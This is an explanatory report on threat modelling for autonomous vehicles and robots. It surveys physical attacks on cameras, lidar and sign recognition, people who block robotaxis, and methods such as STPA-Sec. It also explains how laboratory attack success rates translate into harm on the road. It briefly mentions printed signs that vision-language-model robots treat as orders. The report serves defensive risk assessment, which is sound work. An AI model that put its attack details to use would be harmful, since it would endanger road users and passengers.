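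*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses repeating patterns to make stereo cameras misjudge distance. The paper traces the weakness to how the cameras sample pixels and how their two lenses are calibrated. Simple patterns gave an attacker fine control over the estimated distance. With one commercial camera, the ZED2, the attack could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a road test, projecting a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle for half a second was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular driving program. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

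A team that thinks of attacks on perception as attacks on neural networks would probably miss this attack. It fooled two matching algorithms that contain no neural network, as well as three neural networks and a system that combines stereo images with lidar. The researchers found that existing defences did not work. Their remedy addresses the matching step, using similarity scores to detect and suppress wrong distances.

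An ordinary fence can cause the same error as an attacker's stripes, and Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, says in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* that "it becomes a safety problem".

Researchers in Munich attacked the sensor itself in *Perspective-Shift Attacks Against Optical Perception Sensors*, which appeared at the VehicleSec conference in August 2026. The attacker shifts the view of a car's camera or lidar by putting a particular kind of tape over it. This requires physical contact, but both sensors are on the outside of the car, and Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, points out that few people check theirs for tape. Elektronikpraxis' *Autonome Fahrzeuge gegen Cyberangriffe schützen* (2026) describes the tape as inconspicuous and capable of causing serious accidents. According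 to TUM's *Protecting autonomous vehicles against cyberattacks* (2026), the research aims to develop protection against such attacks.

Digital signatures are of little use against the tape on the lens or an altered road sign. An analyst who starts from the car's networks will tend to trust whatever data the sensor produces. STRIDE's tampering category would cover the tape if the analyst's diagram included the front surface of the lens.

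### People who exploit a robotaxi's caution

Other attacks involve no deception. Carscoops' *PSA* describes a video from September 2026 in which a man hides behind a pole and jumps into the road in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. He keeps trying to provoke a reaction, and the car stops every time. A driver stuck behind it has to change lanes.

In San Francisco in 2023, activists from the group Safe Street Rebel immobilised Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, to protest against the expansion of robotaxi services. Staying stopped was a reasonable response to an unexplained object on the bonnet. The method took no skill, so anyone who saw the group's videos could copy it.

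Two years later, 50 people in the same city ordered Waymo cars to a dead-end street at the same time and did not get in, according to Riley Walz, the programmer who organised the prank. Waymo eventually stopped offering rides in the surrounding blocks until the morning. Walz compared the prank to a denial-of-service attack, which is one of the six STRIDE categories. But a software team testing for denial of service would normally flood the booking server with requests, and 50 bookings would not overload a server. The bottleneck was the street, which is unlikely to appear in a diagram of the booking system.

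These incidents were mostly a nuisance, but the same methods could trap a passenger or block an ambulance. Such attacks are hard to prevent with a software update because making the cars less likely to stop for people would make them more dangerous to everyone else.

### Starting from a loss

One way to find attacks like these is to leave attackers out of the first part of the analysis. William Young and Nancy Leveson developed one such method, STPA-Sec, at MIT. It is a security version of STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), which safety engineers use to study accidents in which no part failed. An analyst first lists unacceptable losses and looks for commands that could lead to them. The analyst then asks why the system might give such a command, and whether someone could make it do so.

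The damage scenarios in a TARA all start from interference with an asset, but an analyst using STPA-Sec can find a dangerous situation in which every asset is intact.

For example, a grocery delivery robot might travel along pavements, cross roads by itself, stop for pedestrians and call a remote operator when it can't continue. One unacceptable loss is an injury to a member of the public. One hazard that could lead to it is the robot blocking somebody's way out of the road.

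The analyst then lists the robot's commands. Suppose there are five: go, stop, turn, unlock the lid and call the operator. Each command can be unsafe in four ways. The system may fail to give it, give it in the wrong situation, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it up for the wrong length of time. For the command to stop, the results might look like this:

| How the command goes wrong | Example for "stop" |
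|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The robot drives into a pedestrian |
| Given in the wrong situation | The robot stops on a kerb ramp while a wheelchair user behind it is still in the road |
| Given too early or too late | The robot stops only after it has entered a cycle lane |
| Lasts too long or ends too soon | The robot stays on a crossing after its path has cleared |

The second row is surprising because stopping is the robot's safe response to nearly everything. A stopped robot has already blocked someone by accident. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a student in Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, reported that a delivery robot had stopped on the ramp she needed to get off the road.

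The next step is to ask what would make the robot stop there. A flat battery, a lost connection, or a person standing at the top of the ramp might do it. An attacker could therefore wait until the robot is on the ramp with a wheelchair user behind it, then step in front of it. The robot would stop for the attacker, as it should, leaving the wheelchair user stuck in traffic.

None of the STRIDE categories would lead an assessor to this attack. The attacker is a pedestrian and does not pose as anything else. Nobody changes any data, hides an action, learns a secret or gains control over the robot beyond what every pedestrian has. Denial of service comes closest, because the robot can't continue. But an assessor who filed the attack there would record the damage as a late delivery and miss the danger to a person who is not a customer.

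The attack needs no expertise, equipment or secret information, and could cause severe harm. It would therefore rank high under the attack-potential method if kerb ramps are common on the route.

The main advantage of STPA-Sec is that it does not require knowledge of attack techniques. A person who had never heard of adversarial patches could fill in the table. The drawback is the amount of work. Five commands with four ways to go wrong make 20 combinations, and a real robot has many more commands, each of which may be unsafe in some places and harmless in others. The results also depend on who does the analysis. A team that had never thought about wheelchair users might have left the second row blank.

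### Listing channels and reversing assumptions

A simpler exercise is to take each decision the system makes and list every outside factor that could change it. For a delivery robot deciding whether to cross a road, the list would include light, sound, heat, radio signals, the ground, map data, the remote operator and the behaviour of people nearby. The analyst then asks who can alter each factor.

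Heat is easy to leave out of a threat model. Some vehicles have thermal cameras, which work in darkness and smoke. heise online's *Study* reports that scientists at the University of Florida found three previously unknown weaknesses in these cameras, connected with image distortion, calibration and the lens. A hot object, whether there by chance or placed deliberately, can trigger these weaknesses and prevent the system from recognising an obstacle.

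Some attacks bypass the vehicle's sensors. Navigation services estimate congestion from the positions that phones report, and people have publicly demonstrated that fake phones can make these services show a traffic jam that doesn't exist. Researchers at Columbia University mention these demonstrations in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026) and propose checking the reports against street cameras. If a fleet used such a service, an outsider could send its cars on a detour of their choosing.

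Listing channels takes little effort, and people without security training can do much of it. A driver, a warehouse worker or a parent may know more than an engineer about how people treat machines. However, the list does not show which influences are harmful, so somebody still has to assess them.

Another exercise starts from what the designers took for granted. The analyst writes down each assumption, reverses it and asks whether anyone could bring the reversed version about. Known attacks fit this pattern well:

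| Assumption | Reversed | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| A laser pulse comes back straight from the object it hit | Something redirected the pulse | Mirrors that deceive lidar |
| Text in the scene is information | The text is an order to the robot | Printed signs |
| The best match between two images is the right one | Several matches are equally good | Stripes |
| A message from a vehicle with valid credentials is true | The sender is lying | False warnings of hard braking |
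| Satellite positioning will reveal a motion-sensor error in time | The attacker acts before the next update | Steering a drone off course |
| A person in the road wants to get across | The person wants the car to stay | Blocking |
| A person who orders a taxi wants a ride | The person wants the car in that street | Mass hailing |

*Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) presents the mirror attack and notes that earlier research on deceiving lidar focused on active methods, such as firing false laser pulses at the sensor. A mirror emits nothing, so a search for suspicious transmissions would not detect it.

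The false braking warnings exploit a system in which cars send each other radio warnings when they brake hard. Cryptography can verify that a message comes from a vehicle with valid credentials, but not that the vehicle is braking.

The drone attack is a clear case of a design choice becoming a weakness. Two widely used autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, keep a drone level using fast readings from its motion sensors and work out its position more slowly with the help of GPS. Jongsoo Han and Seulbae Kim describe in the USENIX programme an attack that adds a small error to the gyroscope, the sensor that measures rotation. The drone responds at once, but the software that estimates its position does not detect the error until GPS updates expose the inconsistency. The attack requires the ability to add such errors and to watch the drone from outside. It steered the drone into a target area with a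 radius of 10 metres more than 85% of the time, got past the built-in safety responses and an advanced detector, and also worked on real drones. Because the weakness comes from combining fast and slow sensors, which is sensible engineering, looking for mistakes in the code would not reveal it.

The exercise is harder than the table suggests, because all the attacks in the right-hand column were already known. An analyst working on a new system has to write the first column without knowing the attacks. The most dangerous assumptions are often those that seem too obvious to write down, such as the assumption that a person who orders a taxi wants to go somewhere.

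### Comparing the drawing with the machine

Most threat models describe the system in its design documents, which may differ slightly from what engineers built. Ma's *Threat Modeling for Autonomous Driving* gives the hypothetical example of a network socket (an opening through which programs exchange messages) inside a self-driving vehicle's computer. The socket requires no authentication, so any program on the computer can use it to send false messages to perception, planning and control. It is missing from the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) because the team worked from architecture diagrams, and the socket is two levels of detail below them.

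Ma, a cybersecurity engineer at the self-driving company PlusAI, describes how a threat model can miss flaws in the code. In most organisations, Ma writes, the security team receives the design documents but never sees the code. In Ma's hypothetical example, the team might record a threat such as false sensor data reaching the localisation software. With the code, it could see that a library doesn't check the length of incoming messages, or that other programs can access the same memory. Developers might also have postponed authentication to meet a deadline.

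Ma proposes reading the code and probing the running system before finalising the threat model. Some of this work overlaps with live attack exercises, but its purpose is to correct the system description that every other method relies on. If the socket is missing from the diagram, an STPA-Sec analysis of that diagram will miss it too.

Comparing a threat model with the real system is expensive because it needs people who can attack software, understand how it works in a vehicle and deal with the regulations, a combination that Ma calls rare. Suppliers may also refuse to share their code. Ma, an engineer, expects hands-on work to overturn half of a team's initial assumptions, though this is an impression and not a measured rate. Even so, an assessor probably could not justify confidence in a threat model that nobody had checked against the real system.

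Ma also warns that attackers can exploit safety functions. Many autonomous vehicles have a watchdog, a program that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop when it detects an anomaly. An attacker who knows what counts as an anomaly can produce one and stop the vehicle at will. Placing a traffic cone on the bonnet has much the same effect and requires no knowledge of the software. An assessor should therefore consider what would happen if somebody triggered each safety response on purpose.

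### What safety engineers do about unknown scenarios

Safety engineers, like security teams, worry about situations missing from their lists. ISO 21448 (2022), the car industry's standard for the safety of the intended functionality, covers harm that occurs when no part is faulty. It divides driving scenarios into four groups: known and safe, known and unsafe, unknown and unsafe, and unknown and safe.

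The manufacturer tries to shrink both unsafe groups. For known unsafe scenarios, engineers can change the design or restrict where the car may drive, and then test the result. They can't directly test scenarios they don't know about, so they search for them with long test drives, simulations and unusual combinations of conditions. Once they find an unsafe scenario, they can deal with it as a known one. The manufacturer then has to argue that the risk from the remaining unknown scenarios is acceptably low, and keep watching for new ones after the car goes on sale.

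This is closer to the problem of unanticipated attacks than anything in a TARA, because the standard allows for an unknown part. It covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road because the car seems to drive itself, but it excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse of the system.

The exclusion is partly a division of labour, since ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks on a car's electronics. It also has a good statistical basis. Suppose a car misjudges a certain arrangement of objects that occurs by chance once in 10 billion kilometres. A test fleet that drives 10 million kilometres will almost certainly never encounter it. That hardly matters for ordinary traffic, because customers will almost never encounter it either, but someone who discovers the arrangement can recreate it deliberately and repeatedly.

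When standards are separate, one weakness can fall to two teams or to neither. If a striped fence confuses a stereo camera, the problem falls under ISO 21448, but if an attacker uses the same stripes, it falls under security. A man who jumps in front of robotaxis for fun fits poorly in either category, because he is neither misusing the car as a driver might nor attacking its electronics.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* offers one way to close this gap for perception software. It pairs a TARA with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which functional-safety engineers use to rate accidental harm. Both start from the same five weaknesses of neural networks: poor performance in unfamiliar conditions, heavy demand for computing power, decisions that people can't explain, implausible outputs and sensitivity to small changes in the input. For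 each weakness, the team asks how it could cause an accident and how an attacker could exploit it.

Some safety problems are almost identical to their security counterparts. A network that fails to detect unfamiliar objects may miss one that is in front of the car by chance or one that an attacker put there. But the researchers consider implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, a fairly small safety problem and a larger security problem. They also point out that an attacker's interference is easier to hide when engineers can't trace how a network reached a decision.

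The method makes good use of what safety teams already know, but it is easy to misapply safety reasoning to attacks. The researchers rate the feasibility of the unfamiliar-object attack as only medium because the input is rare. If "rare" means that such objects seldom turn up in traffic, it is the wrong measure, because an attacker can bring one along.

### Catalogues and automated tools

Catalogues of published attacks are the quickest way to find known techniques. In a *SoK* on humanoid robots, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici collected 39 attacks and 35 defences from 89 papers and sorted them into seven layers, from the robot's physical parts up to its social interactions with people. Gong and colleagues use four layers for robots that run on large AI models, and the outermost covers accountability, regulation and effects on society. An assessor can go through either list in a day or two and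 check whether each entry applies.

These two catalogues are broader than STRIDE because they include people. Surve and colleagues stress that a humanoid robot has no secure perimeter, since anyone in a hospital or public place can walk up to it. They also found that human-robot interaction was the least developed research area. A short section in a catalogue can mean that few attacks exist or that few researchers have looked for them, and the second explanation seems much more likely here. Some of the techniques people use to manipulate one another will probably also work on robots.

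Software can automate part of the analysis. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues) describes DefenseWeaver, a system that replaces the fixed threat libraries of older tools with language models. DefenseWeaver divides a detailed description of a component, including its software versions and interfaces, into small pieces. Language models then propose attack methods for each piece, join them into attack trees (diagrams of the routes to an attacker's goal) and rate the risk.

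In four industrial projects, DefenseWeaver found 11 attack paths that penetration testers confirmed and manufacturers or suppliers fixed, which is good evidence that it finds real weaknesses. The researchers also compared its attack trees with human experts' in six assessments, including ones of a drone and a ship's navigation system. DefenseWeaver's trees scored 105% higher for novelty and 44% higher for matching the system's actual configuration. Companies including Xiaomi have used it to produce more than 8,200 attack trees.

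DefenseWeaver's user supplies the threat scenario, which consists of the attacker's objective (the goal at the top of each attack tree), the entry points and the component under attack. The tool can find an unexpected route from the entertainment system to the door locks, but only if someone has asked about the door locks. For the delivery robot on the kerb ramp, the user would have no such scenario to supply, because the attacker never enters the system. A team could also have a language model propose scenarios, and current models may be quite good at it, but the proposals would still depend on how the team described the robot and its surroundings.

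### Why nobody can show that the list is complete

All these methods can add threats to a threat model, and most will find some that the others miss, but none can show that the model is complete.

Some analyses can be complete in a limited sense. An STPA-Sec team can fill in all 20 combinations for the delivery robot's five commands, and a tool can trace every route through a network diagram. But these checks cover only the commands and connections that somebody wrote down. Ma makes this point about the TARA, calling its apparent completeness "an artifact of the documentation".

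Even a perfect description of the machine would not include every possible cause of a failure. The stop command can go wrong in only four ways, but there is no limit to the reasons a robot might stop on a ramp. A person or a dog could stand there, or someone could leave a box or draw something on the ground that the robot mistakes for an obstacle. To show that a list of causes was complete, the team would have to know every way the physical world and the people in it can affect the robot's sensors, software and operators, and nobody knows that for a delivery robot, let alone for a car.

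A threat model can also become inadequate when the system changes. Burbano and colleagues note that simpler perception networks are not vulnerable to their signs, because those networks don't follow instructions. If a robot's maker installs a vision-language model, the old threat model may no longer be adequate, even if the cameras and motors stay the same. Defences have a similar effect, because they add behaviour that someone can exploit. If the delivery robot's designers teach it to back away when a person blocks the ramp, that person can force it back into the road by walking towards it.

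When a team runs out of ideas for new attacks, that is weak evidence that its list is complete. The team may have stopped finding them because few remain, or because its members have similar backgrounds and are working from the same diagram. Asking people with different experience tests the list better than holding another meeting of the same group. Statisticians can also use how often searchers find new types of attack to estimate how many remain unseen, though only under assumptions about how people search.

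An assessor can address attacks that nobody has identified by looking for defences that remove a hazard whatever its cause. For example, a delivery robot that can climb kerbs could cross the road beside the ramp instead of using it. If the robot stopped, the ramp would stay free, whether the cause was an attacker, a flat battery or something nobody had thought of. The designers would also have to analyse kerb-climbing, since a robot that tips over in the road is a hazard too.

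## From laboratory success rates to harm on the road

Published attack success rates usually measure something narrow, such as how often a neural network misreads an image. The assessor has to work out what such a rate means for a whole vehicle in traffic.

### From a fooled model to a collision

An attack on perception has to pass through several stages before anyone gets hurt. The chance that one attempt ends in a collision is a product in which each factor assumes that the previous stage has already gone wrong:

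P(collision) = P(model fooled) × P(subsystem fooled) × P(wrong manoeuvre) × P(collision after that manoeuvre)

| Stage | Evidence an assessor needs |
|---|---|
| The model is fooled | Error rates at each distance, with and without the attack |
| The subsystem is fooled | Its output after tracking and sensor fusion |
| The car makes a wrong manoeuvre | Tests in which the car reacts to what it perceives |
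| The car hits something | Speeds, gaps and other road users at that place |

Suppose an altered stop sign fools the model on 70% of approaches. The subsystem loses the sign in 10% of those cases, the car drives through in 80% of those, and cross traffic is close enough for a crash in 5% of those. The chance of a collision on each approach is then 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.0028, or about 1 in 360. The laboratory figure of 70% is 250 times as high. But the sign stays up, and if outcomes were independent, 1,000 passing cars would give a 94% chance of at least one collision.

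Most published evidence concerns the first stage. For instance, Burbano and colleagues measured an 82% success rate for printed signs in their driving task, using answers to still images. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system with sensor fusion. Ordinary engineering choices can also stop an attack. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, doesn't predict a path for a barely moving object, so an attack that relies on a false prediction for a parked car would fail against it.

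Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks on stop signs change how a car drives. They printed signs designed to escape detection, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detection models missed them. They then used those error rates in a simulated car with tracking, planning and control. The attacks had an average success rate of about 45% against the models, and the best reached 71.2%. Yet the simulated car never ran a stop sign in ten approaches at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph. The attacks worked best when the car was far from the sign, and the car still recognised the sign before it had to brake.

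The 71.2% overstates the attack's effect. It is the average over nine distance bands, and the model, YOLO v2, could not detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. Averaged the same way, the miss rate for the unaltered sign is 66.4%, so the attack added about five percentage points. Without a baseline, an attack success rate can include failures the detector would have made anyway. Production cars also fail without an attacker. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, sorted such lane-keeping failures into errors of perception, planning and control.

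The team that reported the zero also redesigned the attacks to account for how large a sign looks from each distance and where the car has to start braking. These changes raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points. The first result therefore reflected a weakness in the old attacks that new ones need not share.

### Traffic-sign attacks on production cars

Several of the same researchers then tried published attacks on cars that people can buy. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They do not reveal which four of these five models they used: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised both stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs, one recognised only stop signs, and two recognised only speed-limit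 signs, giving five pairs of car and sign.

The researchers chose three attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) that use stickers to hide a sign from the detector. Manufacturers keep their software secret, so the team designed each attack on public detection models and hoped it would carry over to the cars. Security researchers call this a transfer attack. Using two public models for each attack gave 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations to test.

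The team drove each car towards the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons, three times per combination. An attack counted as successful if the car's display did not show the sign when a driver would have needed it. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. The signs were not on any map, so a car could not have used map data to display a sign its camera had missed.

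In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack had no effect in any run. In the other two, it worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations in which it worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

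The published success rates did not even predict which attack would do best. FTE had by far the highest rate, and its inventors had reported success against an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four of these cars. RP2 had the lowest rate, yet it was completely reliable in one combination.

If the 30 combinations were independent draws from a single population, 2 successes would give an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 22.1% for the success rate. They are not, because the researchers chose attacks that had already been shown to transfer and cars they could get, and results for the same car share its camera and software. Both successes involved the stop-sign function of one car, where two of the six versions worked. All 24 combinations for the other four pairs of car and function failed.

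Counting pairs of car and sign gives one vulnerable pair out of five, with an exact interval from 0.5% to 71.6%. This interval also assumes random sampling, but it better shows how little we can learn about other cars from five pairs. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because they counted every car sold by five brands after testing one model from each of four.

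The 6.67% average overstates the danger to the three cars that resisted every attack and badly understates it for the fourth. An attacker with that fourth car could try six stickers, find one that worked and use it again. Chakraborty and Chen rank stickers among the most likely attacks, and stickers remain cheap and easy to use even if most fail.

The tests also checked only what appeared on the display. They are good evidence about the recognition subsystem, but they do not show whether any car or its driver would have gone through the junction.

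### How sign memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were storing signs in memory. To test this, they showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most, but these three kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

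Memory makes hiding a sign harder. If the car recognises the sign once on the way, it will remember it, so the attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could register the sign. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once. Let f₁ to fₘ be the success rates at m independent moments. The success rates for the whole approach are:

hiding = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

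When every moment has the same success rate f, these become fᵐ and 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. The table compares a hiding attack that has a 90% chance of working at each moment with an appearing attack that has only a 10% chance.

| Independent moments | Hiding, 90% per moment | Appearing, 10% per moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

With 20 moments, the attack that looked nearly useless is seven times as likely to succeed as the one that looked excellent.

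The number of moments is the distance over which the car can see the sign, divided by the car's speed and by the time it needs to register a sign. At 30 mph, a car covers 30 metres in about 2.2 seconds. That gives it 20 moments if it needs 0.11 seconds to register a sign, but only about two if it needs a full second. Wang and colleagues know that one second was enough for the three cars, but they don't know the shortest time that would be enough.

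They recalculated published results over a range of speeds and registration times, for attackers with full knowledge of the detection model. The average success rate of SIB's hiding attack fell from 87.1% per frame to 45.1% per approach, and FTE's fell from 47.5% to 5.2%. SIB's other attack, which makes a false sign appear, had a success rate of 87.6% per approach. In transfer attacks, SIB's success rates per approach were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing.

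These formulas assume that the moments are independent, but they probably aren't. The sticker, the sunlight and the camera stay much the same throughout an approach, so a detector that misses the sign once is likely to miss it again. In the extreme case, an attack succeeds at all 20 moments or at none. The hiding attack then works 90% of the time and the appearing attack 10%, the same as their success rates at a single moment.

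Partial correlation gives results between those for independent and fully correlated moments. Suppose the hiding attack's success rate per moment is 99% on half of all approaches, perhaps those in good light, and 81% on the rest. The average is still 90%, but the chance of success in all 20 moments is (0.99²⁰ + 0.81²⁰) / 2, or about 42%, instead of the 12% for independent moments. For an appearing attack with rates of 1% and 19%, the chance of success at least once falls from 88% to 58%. Correlation therefore makes hiding a sign easier and faking one harder. The two successful attacks on the production car worked in all three runs despite its memory, which suggests that they fooled it almost continuously.

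Correlation between misses also weakens the earlier simulation result. The simulated car missed signs at random in each frame, so a long run of misses was unlikely. If a real detector's misses come in runs, the old attacks might have caused some violations after all.

Memory only partly explains the 28 failures. The one car without it resisted all six attacks, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The slow speed of the tests also matters, because a car at 5 mph has six times as many moments to register a sign as it does at 30 mph. By the same formulas, a hiding attack that failed on the roof could do better on a road. The team tried only hiding attacks on the production cars, so the low success rate doesn't apply to attacks that show false signs, which memory makes easier.

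### Lidar spoofing at road speed

False laser pulses can add a fake object to a lidar's measurements or erase a real one. In earlier physical tests, the targeted lidar moved at 5 km/h or less. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, presented in February 2025) reports attacks on a lidar mounted on a car travelling at up to 60 km/h. The researchers placed their equipment beside a private road, tracked the approaching sensor from about 110 metres away, and tried to erase a pedestrian standing near the lane.

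The tests used two recent sensors, the Hesai AT128 and the Livox Horizon. The AT128 has pulse fingerprinting, a timing pattern that helps a lidar recognise its own pulses. An older attack targeted the Livox Horizon. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian when the attacked car was driving at 60 km/h.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
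|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

For the Horizon, this is strong evidence that the detector was fooled. Sato and colleagues give a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. If the system takes half a second to react, the car travels another 8 metres before braking, so it can't stop in time if it first detects the pedestrian at less than 28 metres. The attack hid the pedestrian completely until the car was 30 metres away.

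In the AT128 results, the attack's 50% success rate at 20 to 30 metres is no higher than the detector's miss rate without an attack. The attack made a large difference farther away, but a reader who looked only at its success rates would overestimate its effect in the last 30 metres.

Evidence about the rest of the chain comes from much slower tests. The researchers used a small autonomous vehicle that ran Autoware, an open-source driving program, and detected objects only with lidar. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. During the attack, it drove into the car at a test speed of up to 5 km/h. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a nonexistent wall and stayed there as long as the attack continued.

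Sato and colleagues think a high-speed crash is very likely feasible. That is reasonable for a vehicle that relies on lidar alone. For a robotaxi with cameras and radar, the tests are much weaker evidence, because the test vehicle had no other sensor to check the lidar against. Safety often limits the speed of such experiments. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), which describes attacks on lidar with electromagnetic signals, the researchers kept the moving target below 10 km/h for that reason.

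A sensor with pulse fingerprinting may resist one attack and still be vulnerable to an adapted version of it. The older attack could erase at most about 20% of the points measured by the AT128 and another fingerprinting sensor, the Hesai XT32. An assessor could have correctly concluded that both resisted the best attack available at the time. Sato and colleagues then adapted the attack to the way the sensors scan, and it erased 100% of the AT128's points and 96% of the XT32's within the targeted area.

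Something similar happened with localisation. In real-world tests, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used false laser returns to shift a vehicle's estimated position by at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane. Such attacks often failed on city streets and indoors, where a lidar has plenty of features to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) changed the shape and timing of the false returns and succeeded much more often there. It also introduced a defence that detects the attack by comparing lidar data with data from the vehicle's motion sensors.

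Defences also keep improving. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a sensor chip that identifies its own pulses by strength as well as timing. The chip protected 73% of the measured points during an attack. An assessor should apply that figure only to the attack tested, since attackers have already adapted to defences that use timing alone.

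### Estimating the harm

The harm from a car's wrong decision depends on its surroundings. A needless emergency stop may be fatal with a lorry behind but is harmless on an empty road. Researchers can estimate the consequences in a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what it perceives next. In an open-loop test, the software processes a recorded drive, so its decisions do not affect what it perceives.

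*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) covers both kinds of test for cars that share perception data.

In the closed-loop simulation, one car shared false positions for a nearby vehicle that were off by no more than half a metre. When the false position put a vehicle from the next lane in the victim's path, the victim braked on a clear road. When it moved a stopped vehicle out of the path, the victim failed to brake. In the worst case, the victim was still travelling at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left before impact. The researchers' own defence detected the attack in all 22 runs.

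Errors in an open-loop test are poor evidence of harm on the road. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which covers attacks on driving models that reason in words, reports that the effect on safety varied with the model and the incident. Sometimes an attack hid one failure by pushing an already unstable car onto a different path.

The choice of scenes matters just as much. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested an adversarial patch in scenes from recorded drives. On one drive, the patch raised the collision rate of a planning program called GTRS-Dense from 16.7% to 33.3%. Across all the drives, the program's collision rate with patches was no higher than 3.7%. An attacker who can choose where to put the patch may be able to achieve a rate closer to 33.3%, so an assessor needs to know how common places with such high rates are and how easily an attacker could recognise one.

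Some attacks bypass perception, which can make the chain from attack to harm easier to document. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes a simulation in which cars broadcast their speeds to each other. A stationary car reported a false speed, and the car behind it responded by requesting a speed of 18 metres per second. It accelerated from 0.57 metres per second and hit the stationary car two seconds later at 6.57 metres per second, or about 24 km/h. The logs connect the false message to the command, the movement and the crash. They do not show how often this would happen in real traffic, or whether a real car's emergency braking would have prevented it.

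The assessor then has to convert physical results into a measure of harm. In their lane-keeping study, ud din and Ahmed assigned no severity to an attack that left the car in its lane, a middle grade to a departure shorter than a second, and the top grade to a longer one. Such grades are convenient, but estimating harm in money or injuries requires the whole range of outcomes. Suppose a false emergency stop causes no harm in 95% of cases, $20,000 of damage in 4.9%, and an injury costing $5 million in 0.1%. The average harm is $980 + $5,000 = $5,980. More than four-fifths of that average comes from the injury, which would probably not occur in 100 tests.

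Harm also depends heavily on speed. A car at 60 km/h has 144 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 5 km/h, so the collision with the inflatable car is strong evidence about the software's decisions but very weak evidence about injuries.

### When a whole fleet shares a weakness

Fleets with the same average risk per vehicle can differ greatly in the risk that many vehicles are affected at once. If each of 1,000 robotaxis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being successfully attacked in a year, the expected number of affected cars is one. If the attacks are independent, the chance that ten or more cars are affected is about 1 in 10 million. But if all the cars depend on one server, the same average could come from a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attacker stops all of them at once.

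The spread around the average depends on the correlation between cars. If N cars each have a probability p of being affected, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the variance of the number affected is:

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

With 1,000 cars, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance 11 times as large as it would be for independent cars, and a correlation of 1 makes it 1,000 times as large.

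The average harm per car may also be wrong if it comes from a single-car test. Traffic can go around one robotaxi stopped in a lane, but a thousand stopped at the same time could block the routes that ambulances and recovery trucks need. The total harm could then be far more than 1,000 times that of one car.

How many cars an attack affects depends on how it reaches them. A sticker on a stop sign can fool only the cars that pass it, even if every car of that model has the same weakness, so causing trouble across a city would take many stickers. A false message from a shared server can reach all the cars at once.

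More than a third of software vulnerabilities in connected cars come from shared external apps, websites and cloud services, according to *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers* (McRae, 2026). A weakness in a standard can spread even further, across manufacturers. *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (Georgia Tech, 2026) reports seven previously unknown flaws in new standards for communication between a car's computers. These flaws could let attackers take control of important driver-assistance functions.

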